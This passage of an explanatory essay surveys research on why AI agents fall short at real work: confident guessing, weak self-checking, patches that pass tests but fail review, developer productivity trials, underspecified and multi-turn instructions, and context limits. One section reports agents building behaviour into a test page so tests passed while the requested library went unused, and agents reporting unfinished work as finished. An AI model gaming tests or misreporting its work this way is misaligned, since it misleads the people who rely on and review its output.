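Scores have since risen a great deal. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a best score of 44 and a highest accuracy of 67% on the original questions. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. Its leaderboard for the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

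The published scores and rates make it possible to work out roughly how each model behaved.

| Model | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

(Rounding makes the last row add up to 101%.)

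Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher because it usually declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. If each error deducted three points and the models' answers stayed the same, Gemini 4 Carbon would still score about 45, while Fable 5.1 would fall to nearly zero. A user who can easily check answers might prefer Fable 5.1, but Gemini 4 Carbon looks safer for unsupervised work.

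Guessing is still common among the strongest models. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test. But it gives a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it doesn't get right. For Gemini 4 Argon the rate is 4%, so developers can train a capable model to hold back. However, a low rate doesn't by itself show that a model knows much. On the original questions, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined almost everything it didn't know.

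Longer deliberation seems to have contributed little to the highest scores. Developers let users set how much effort a model puts into an answer. On v1.1, Fable 5.1 got 67% right at its second-highest setting and 68% at its highest. On the original questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up. Both comparisons are between high settings, so they don't rule out a larger benefit from the first few seconds of thought. Still, GPT-5 was among the ten most accurate models in 2025 even with its reasoning set to the minimum.

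### Looking it up

A search tool can supply many of the facts a model lacks, and the model can use reasoning to find them. o3 and o4-mini could search the web in the middle of their chains of thought, read the results and then search again. To answer a question that it could not have answered by thinking alone, the model has to choose a query, compare sources and decide when it has enough evidence. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess* (2025) introduced a benchmark that measures whether search agents base their reasoning on the evidence they found, recover from poor results and judge correctly when they can answer.

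Search probably improves accuracy on simple questions by a large amount. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that some models achieved nearly 100% accuracy on SimpleQA, whereas o3 had scored 49% in April. The company did not name the models or explain how they reached that score. Search is the most likely reason, because most SimpleQA answers are easy to find online and the models' stored knowledge is unlikely to have doubled in five months. But these scores give only a rough idea of the gain, because they don't come from a controlled comparison of one model with and without search.

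Web search helps less when the searcher doesn't understand the subject. Artificial Analysis reports that on GPQA's Diamond set, experts with PhDs got 65% of questions right, while skilled people from other fields got only 34%, even with web access. Guessing among the four options would have got them 25%.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has to recognise the context and the acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and each invented a different expansion, one of them a closed-end investment fund. A search could have found one correct answer, the Production Guild of Great Britain, but if the user meant something else, the model would have to work out from the conversation which meaning fitted.

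A model also has to identify when it needs to search. If it is confident in a wrong answer, it may not look anything up, and if it is too unsure of a right one, it wastes time and money on unnecessary searches. Recognising gaps in its own knowledge is therefore more valuable once a model has tools. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which has less knowledge but guesses less, may be well suited to working with tools.

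### What nobody wrote down

A model can find a fact by searching only if somebody has recorded it somewhere the model can reach. This is true of statutes, software manuals and most of the facts tested in AA-Omniscience, whose questions come from published sources. A company's contracts and old emails are not on the public web, but an employer can give the model access to them.

Other facts were never recorded. Kalai and colleagues use the example of an unlisted birthday, which no amount of searching will reveal. In most jobs the missing facts are more useful, such as why a team's programmers avoid a particular function or which customers will tolerate a late delivery. An employee learns them over months in the job. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about what stops AI from automating most office work. Its *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* lists this kind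 of learning among the main obstacles, because real work requires a lot of context about the role and its aims.

A new employee would get some of this context by asking a colleague. A model can also ask if someone is available to answer, but first it has to recognize that context is missing. The experts also complained that models often seem confident when they are wrong, and a model may fill the gap with a plausible guess instead of asking.

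## Code that passes its tests but is not ready to use

A worker who has all the necessary facts still needs to know whether the finished work is right. This should be easiest in software, because a computer can run the code and compare the result with the correct one, which is partly why agents are strongest at coding. But code can pass every automated test and still not be good enough for a project to use, and then somebody has to find and fix what the tests missed.

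### Writing code and checking it

A software test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. One task in METR's *Research Update* (2025) was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that cutting "hello" from position 0 to position 3 gives "hel". A family emoji looks like one character, but the computer stores it as several joined together, and a poorly written function splits it. The project's own 26 test cases covered this, along with emoji skin tones and a word in Hindi.

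A programmer who doesn't know about joined emoji will probably write a function that breaks them and won't think to test one, so the code will pass all of the programmer's own tests. Checking your own work is a different skill from producing it, because the same misunderstanding can cause a fault and hide it. Checking can also take more imagination, because the tests have to anticipate the many ways the code might fail to meet each requirement. A set of tests covers only the cases somebody thought of, unlike a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step holds.

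Training that rewards a model for passing tests can widen the gap between code that passes and code that is ready to use. Under the method DeepSeek used for R1, two attempts that pass all the tests earn the same accuracy reward, even if one is clearly written and the other is too tangled to maintain. The model therefore gets better at whatever the tests measure and improves at the rest only by accident. Developers could have another model grade style and documentation, but it might be as lenient as the automated judge in the Remote Labor Index.

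### Models reviewing their own answers

Before reasoning models appeared, some researchers hoped that a model could correct its mistakes if asked to look again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking a model a question, asking it to review its answer for problems, and then asking the question again with the review included. The model got no outside feedback on whether its answer was right.

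The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, the school word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
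| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Two rounds of review reduced GPT-4's correct answers on a sample of 200 word problems from 191 to 178. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer to a word problem, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the revisions as soon as the answer was right. Accuracy rose because the model could no longer change a correct answer. Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction using this kind of set-up, which has little practical use because anyone with the answer key already has the answers.

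Independent attempts used the extra computation better than debate did. A majority vote among nine answers raised the accuracy of an earlier version of GPT-3.5 on the word problems from 76.7% to 88.2%. Three copies of the model debating for two rounds also produced nine responses, but reached only 83.0%.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. Every model lost a meaningful amount of accuracy except DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Non-reasoning models also recovered from some of the errors, so the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models probably strengthened an ability that was already there.

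Models may notice a planted error more easily than their own. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined how eight reasoning models rechecked their first answers to mathematics problems before committing to a final one. More than 90% of the rechecks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Rechecking used 17% to 48% of all tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy.

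Reviewing their first answers no longer makes the models less accurate, at least on this kind of problem, but it corrects few mistakes. Reasoning models are more accurate mainly because they get more answers right the first time. Kang and colleagues did not count any checking before the first answer, so deliberation may catch more mistakes than these figures suggest. But mathematics is a favourable case for checking, since a model can recompute every step, whereas it has no such way to check whether a maintainer will find its code readable.

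### Human review of code that passed

Contributors to large open-source projects propose changes, called patches, through pull requests. A maintainer reviews each patch and decides whether to merge it into the code that everyone uses. METR gave 18 real issues from two such projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The issues had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the tests that the human author had written for each change.

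Its code passed those tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none fit to merge without further work.

| Defect | Share of the 11 patches that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Faulty formatting or type declarations | 73% | 75% |
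| Other problems of quality, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Four patches are too few for precise comparisons, but those that passed the tests don't seem to have had better documentation or formatting than those that failed. Each defect might be quick to fix, perhaps with one more instruction to the agent, but a maintainer wants a patch with no defects, and every patch had at least three of the five kinds.

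METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the original work took. The estimates are rough, because METR's staff could see the human solution when they made them, and the maintainers of a smaller project might have been less strict. The agent also had only a basic scaffold and one attempt.

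METR (2026) improved on this comparison by asking four active maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches that five models had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified, where an automatic grader runs the project's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. METR corrected for this by treating 68% as a perfect score, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

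Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, a model's adjusted score was 24 percentage points lower than its benchmark score. Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or did not fix the original problem.

The reasons patches failed changed between models. Claude Opus 4 passed review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. METR also saw hints that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but this trend largely disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

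METR doesn't regard the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Human contributors normally revise a patch after review, and the agents had no chance to do so. Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI points out that the tests in such benchmarks may be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change rather than any valid solution. In METR's small check, the tests were too strict for one of 27 issues.

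### A trial with experienced developers

A tool can save time even if its work needs repair. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, that tested whether AI saved developers time. The 16 participants had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each one, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

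The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The recorded time included any changes that a reviewer demanded, so developers could not look faster by submitting worse code.

| Source | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
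| Measured | +19% |

The margin of error for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. The developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them faster. This may be why they kept using it, even though they were free to work without it on any task.

Checking AI output accounted for part of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve an issue, then discarded everything and did the work by hand. In the work measured from screen recordings, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of developers' time and waiting for it took 4%. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that would be about 11 minutes of review and five of waiting. Even if AI saved no coding time, these would not add up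 to the 19 extra minutes, so review can't explain the whole slowdown. Developers also spent time writing prompts, and their screens were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time than when they worked without AI.

Another likely cause was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project that nobody had written down. One developer said that the AI behaved like a new contributor and "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another knew that a certain line had to stay because of an odd case of backward compatibility, where older data or programs still relied on it. The model had no access to this information, and the developer found it hard to explain. A code comment or a test for that case would have helped, but a mature project may have hundreds of such details, and the people who know them rarely need to write them down.

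AI seemed most useful when the developer was new to the work. One developer using a tool for the first time estimated that the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. The slowdown also appeared larger on tasks that developers knew well.

But unwritten knowledge doesn't explain most of the defects that METR found in the agent's patches. The issues the agent worked on came from two of the projects in the trial, where discussion takes place in public, and METR judged that an agent could solve them without private information. The agent could read the standards for tests and documentation but failed to meet them.

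### Signs of improvement, and a trial that became hard to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits in 4% less. Both margins of error include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

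METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the trial missed people and tasks that stood to gain the most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made the time per task hard to measure.

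METR estimated an overall speed-up of only about 6%. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), finds speed-ups of roughly 5% to 25% depending on the developers and tasks, and an overall speed-up of about 20% after adjusting for differences between them. It uses assumptions chosen to favour high speed-ups, to test how much the missing tasks might matter. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the present, but the trial can't show how large the benefit has become.

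### When checking costs more than it saves

Suppose a developer would need H minutes to do a task alone. With an agent, the developer spends B minutes briefing it, C minutes checking the result and F minutes fixing it. The agent saves time only if

B + C + F < H

In METR's comparison, a developer needed about 78 minutes to do a task alone and 42 minutes to fix the agent's patch, so using the agent saved time only if briefing it and checking its work took less than 36 minutes. For patches that passed the tests, fixing took 26 minutes, which raises that limit to 52. The time the agent spends working doesn't count if the developer can do something else meanwhile.

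Some attempts are not worth fixing. If a share q of them is worth fixing and the developer redoes the rest from scratch, the condition becomes

B + C + qF + (1 − q)H < H

which simplifies to

B + C < q(H − F)

With F at 26 minutes and only half of the attempts worth fixing, the time available for briefing and checking drops from 52 minutes to 26. Shorter tasks leave even less time. METR's lowest estimate for repairing a patch that had passed its tests was 15 minutes, so a 20-minute task needing the same repair would leave the developer five minutes to explain the job and read the code. This helps explain how a tool that often gets the main function right could still slow down an expert, for whom H is small. A novice has a larger H but is also more likely to miss a fault.

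A developer can skip the check and accept the risk. If reading a patch takes 20 minutes and an undetected fault leads to five hours of extra work later, reading is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 20/300, or about 7%, assuming the reader would catch it. At a 20% chance of a fault, skipping the check adds an hour of later work on average. At 2% it adds six minutes, so the developer can reasonably stop reading. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore save a lot of time if it brings the chance of a fault below the threshold. But to be confident that it has, the developer needs to know the fault rate, which requires carefully checking at least a sample of the work.

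The same limit applies to whole companies. If a team has ten hours a week for review and each change takes half an hour, it can accept only 20 changes a week, even if its agents write 200. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found this kind of bottleneck in records of coding activity, task lists and calendars from 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding assistants and agents both made programmers more productive at writing code, but the amount of finished software did not increase as much. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision. Woodruff (2026) notes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the paper's November revision extends the data to August 2026 and covers more than 720,000 engineers.

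Data from Faros AI, a company that monitors software teams, suggest a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, reports that among the 22,000 developers in the data, individual gains persisted into May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains.

### How late-2026 agents check their work

Current agents routinely write and run tests before they hand over their code. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measured how good those tests are. The researchers wrote a detailed specification for each of 165 open-source programs. They also made an average of 74 faulty versions per program, each of which broke one requirement. Agents had to write a full set of tests from the specification alone, and were scored on the share of faulty versions those tests caught. In a separate task, the same agents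 wrote the program itself, and the researchers ran it against a reference set of tests. A coding agent had built that set from the project's own tests and the original program's behaviour.

| Model | Faulty versions its tests caught | Its tests that were valid | Reference tests that its own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
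| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |

The agents understood the specifications well enough to build most of each program. Few of their tests were wrong, but the tests covered too little. One program's search command had to accept several files, and the faulty version ignored the second. Opus 5 caught the fault by testing the command with two files, but GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one.

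More deliberation did help here. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 31.3% of the faults at low reasoning effort and 46.5% at its highest setting, for about five times the cost. Access to a working copy of the program made almost no difference, so unclear specifications were not the main problem. Opus 5 made its own faulty versions of 33 of the 165 programs without being told to, probably to check whether its tests would catch them. Human testers also use this method. The benchmark's faults may not resemble those in everyday software, but its specifications are much more detailed than normal documentation, which should make the task easier.

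Giving an agent good tests written by someone else solves one problem and can create another. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive table as a library, a package of code that other programmers could reuse in their own applications. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both with high reasoning settings. In six runs, they had no access to the researchers' 222 tests and relied on simple tests of their own, which included no clicking or dragging. They delivered real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the researchers' tests.

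In another 12 runs, the agents could run the 222 tests as often as they liked, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. Eleven of these runs ended with 221 or 222 tests passing. But the tests needed a demonstration page to run on, and in seven of the runs the agent had built some or all of the behaviour into that page, leaving the matching parts of the library unused or missing. When the researchers disabled the resizing code in one such library, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In another run, the agent produced a single file of 1,758 lines instead of a library and described it as the finished component.

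The tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them all, so the agents did not cheat in the usual sense. The instructions had asked for reusable parts, but no test checked for them. In six of the 12 runs, the instructions also said that the tests were an aid, not the goal. The Claude agent kept its library in use in all three of its runs with that warning, while the GPT-5.5 agent did so only in the one where it never ran the tests. One task and two agents can't show how common this behaviour is, but *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, found similar faults. The products looked complete and worked on the visible examples but often failed on new cases, and some agents reported finishing work that their own records showed was unfinished.

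*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers. Among other evidence, it cites the rise in SWE-bench scores from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But those scores come from automatic tests, and METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed such tests. A stronger argument would be that a second agent might not share the first one's misunderstandings. Results from Egashira and colleagues give some idea of how much this might help with writing tests. Opus 5's tests caught 54% of all the faulty versions, and adding tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%.

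## Instructions that arrive in pieces: underspecified tasks

An agent can check its work only against requirements it knows about. A benchmark question normally states all of them, because the grader needs one right answer. A request at work is usually underspecified. The client may forget a requirement, think it too obvious to mention, or notice it only after seeing a draft. Some of the client's wishes may also conflict.

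### What a brief leaves out

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a client who commissions software to process cancellations. The brief might say only that customers who cancel should get their money back. Whether the client accepts the program could depend on which cancellations qualify for a refund, whether somebody has to approve them first, and what happens to those nobody approves. A program that refunds everyone who cancels would match the brief and run without errors, but the client would still reject it.

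Other gaps are easier to overlook. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) includes a request to count "quick pit stops" without defining "quick." Another request is for countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently. A third is for statistics on northern California schools, but it names southern ones.

### One instruction in several messages

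In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user supplies the requirements one at a time, as is common in practice. They cite an experiment in which people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window did so only 34% of the time.

The researchers took tasks from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that his opponent is his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that some of them melt. A model that answers before the last message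 will probably get three hours.

A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever piece fit the conversation. Nobody told the tested model that more information would follow. It could propose an answer after any message, and its best answer counted, so it had more chances to get the task right than a model that received everything at once.

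Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, which could lower scores by itself. To test this, the researchers put the reworded pieces into a single message as a list. Models then scored 95.1% of what they had scored with the original instruction, so the rewording had little effect. When the same pieces came in separate messages, scores fell by an average of 39% relative to the original. The main experiment covered 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

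The control matters because rewording lowers performance more in some settings than in others. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same comparison to 750 questions that require combining several facts. Performance losses from separate messages were widespread, but for some systems much of the total loss came from the rewording.

Each model attempted each instruction ten times, which let the researchers separate a loss of ability from a loss of reliability. A model that averages 60% might lack ability, always solving six instructions out of ten and never the other four, or it might be unreliable, solving nearly every instruction but only on six or seven attempts out of ten. Laban and colleagues measured ability by a model's 90th-percentile score and unreliability by the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores.

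When instructions arrived in pieces, the models' ability fell by 16% on average, while their unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a model's good and bad attempts at the same instruction was about 50 points. Most of the models could still do much of the work, but an employer who sees a single attempt can't tell whether it was one of the good ones.

### Reasoning models lost as much

Two of the 15 models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were included to test whether deliberation helps. The table compares them with two OpenAI models that don't deliberate at length. Each pair of figures shows the score with the full instruction, then the score with the split one. The last column covers all six kinds of task.

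| Model | Code | Database queries | School mathematics | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.4 → 53.0 | 92.0 → 35.4 | 81.6 → 63.1 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 → 70.9 | 92.1 → 31.5 | 95.5 → 67.3 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 → 72.6 | 93.0 → 46.0 | 91.7 → 70.7 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4 → 61.3 | 93.6 → 42.3 | 93.8 → 67.9 | 42% |

Laban and colleagues think the main problem is that models answer too early. A model fills the gaps in the request with assumptions, proposes a full solution, and then sticks to it when the user supplies the real requirements. In the code and mathematics tasks, scores averaged 64% when the model waited until the last fifth of the conversation to propose an answer, but 31% when it proposed one in the first fifth. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a full instruction, perhaps because they contained leftovers from earlier attempts.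 Reasoning models may be especially prone to this, since their responses were a third longer and longer responses tend to contain more assumptions.

Those figures are only correlations, but another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. After a split conversation failed, the user told the model that its answers were wrong and repeated every piece in one final message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%. But it scored 91% when it received a similar list at the start, so the earlier exchange must have lowered its score. The researchers also tried telling GPT-4o in advance that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification, but its average rose by only about one point.

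### Missing information and poor inference

By the end of each of these conversations, the model had all the information it needed. Its remaining mistakes came from combining the pieces incorrectly. Better reasoning could in principle fix those mistakes, but not ones caused by a requirement that the client never mentions.

Suppose a client's brief leaves four choices open, each with two equally plausible options. Sixteen different programs would then fit the brief. A model that reasons for an hour has the same 1 in 16 chance of picking the one the client wants as a model that reasons for a second, because only the client knows which options they want.

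The options are rarely equally plausible, and deliberation can narrow them. A model can look through the client's files or work out what a business of that kind would normally want. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, added a system that rewrote a user's messages as explicit instructions, based on patterns in earlier interactions, which significantly reduced the loss in performance. That should work better for a regular client than for a new one. The agent has to ask about whatever remains uncertain.

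Asking has a cost too, since a client who has to answer 50 questions might as well do the job. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, R the cost of redoing the work if it is wrong, and c the cost of interrupting the client. Asking is worthwhile when

c < (1 − p) × R

If a question takes five minutes of the client's time and a wrong guess wastes two hours, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5/120, or about 4%. If the mistake would take only ten minutes to fix, it should ask only when that chance is above 50%. The agent therefore has to estimate its chance of being wrong realistically, which is difficult for models that are often confident when they are wrong.

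### Agents that may ask

Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI tested this judgement on 300 software and database tasks. Human annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, and the agent could question a simulated colleague. The colleague supplied a missing piece only if the agent asked about it specifically, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

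| Model | Database, full information | Database, may ask | Software, full information | Software, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked about gaps in their instructions and made assumptions instead, so they resolved only 14% to 27% of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but only about a quarter of its questions on the software tasks were relevant.

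The test's design lowers the scores. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never completed without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in only about 14% of attempts. Because the tasks were selected this way, the results don't measure how often everyday tasks require a question, but they show that these agents often failed to notice when one was necessary.

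An agent can't always solve this by asking everything at the start, because many gaps become apparent only once the work has begun. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the written database task but not explore the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps. A request for "quick" stops may look complete until the agent opens the data and finds a column of times with no cut-off for "quick".

In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested agents under more favourable conditions. They built 100 tasks from real software jobs on Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent was told to clarify important details and could ask a simulated client any number of questions before it began coding. It then had to finish alone, and a task counted as a success only if the software passed every test. For two of the smaller models, the researchers also measured results in two other conditions, one where the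 agent asked no questions and one where it was given the full requirements.

| Model | No questions | After questioning the client | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

All the models ran at their highest reasoning setting, so GPT-5.6 Luna scored 6% with extensive reasoning but no answers from the client. Part of that failure may matter less than it seems, because the tests require the program to accept particular inputs and commands, which an agent may not learn without asking. But asking had a very large effect, even though neither model got everything it needed from its questions. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67% of the tasks after questioning the client.

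The researchers also quizzed each agent on the requirements, separately from the coding, which helps to distinguish missing information from poor inference. When the client had fully disclosed a requirement that was missing from the original request, the agents contradicted it or couldn't explain it only 3% to 6% of the time, so the larger problem was probably the requirements they never got from the client. But asking more questions wouldn't have prevented every failure, because the two smaller models failed 25% and 29% of the tasks even with full requirements.

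### Whether newer models cope better

Developers now train models on long interactions, so newer models might infer more of what a user wants and lose track less often. Laban's team repeated the split-instruction experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

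The improvement in programming has continued. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulated users who added details, revised them and switched between related tasks. After six such changes, GPT-5.5 fell from 86% to 80% on a sample of only 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86% to 84%. These are drops of three issues and one issue. On school mathematics, which is much easier, GPT-5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5%.

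*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, reused 414 of the original split tasks and found the same contrast. Across eight models, average accuracy fell from 91.7% when a task arrived in one message to 55.4% when it arrived in several. Two of the newer models did much better on code than on anything else.

| Model | Code | School mathematics | Database queries | Tool calls |
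|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |

These averages probably make current models look worse than they are. The eight models include some small, older ones, and each response was limited to 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning. Five of the eight scored 42% or 43% on the split database tasks despite differing greatly in ability, which suggests that something in the set-up was limiting them all.

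Still, some of the mistakes are hard to blame on the set-up. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20. The user suggested changing Jairus's rate to $0.90 and then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used the rejected rate anyway and put the difference in their earnings at $8 instead of $6. Across the eight models, a suggestion that the user later rejected lowered accuracy by another eight points.

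Training aimed at the problem seems to help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to behave in long conversations as they do when they receive everything at once, which largely closed the gap between the two. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to keep a short running summary of what the user had told them. Although the training used only school mathematics, the models also improved on harder mathematics and on questions about long documents.

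Models can also be trained to know when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for filling gaps in its instructions while asking few irrelevant questions. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over between database and software work. This suggests that it learned to notice in general when it lacks information, rather than learning a list of questions to ask.

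## Running a shop for months: context and memory

A model that has all its requirements still has to keep track of them. In the split-instruction experiments, that meant combining a handful of messages. Someone who runs a shop has to remember orders, prices and complaints for months. An AI model doing the same job can take in only a limited amount of text at once, may use that text badly, and normally retains nothing after the session ends.

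### What fits, what the model uses and what lasts

A context window has to hold everything the model is working from, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the output of its tools. GPT-3's window held about 2,000 tokens and GPT-4 Turbo's held 128,000. Some models now accept a million. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared a million tokens to days of human learning.

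At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, an eight-hour day of thought comes to roughly 48,000 tokens. A million tokens would therefore cover about 21 working days, and six months in a job would need about six million. Documents and screenshots would take up much more room. Longer context windows also need much more computation, because a standard transformer compares each new token with every earlier one. A text ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons.

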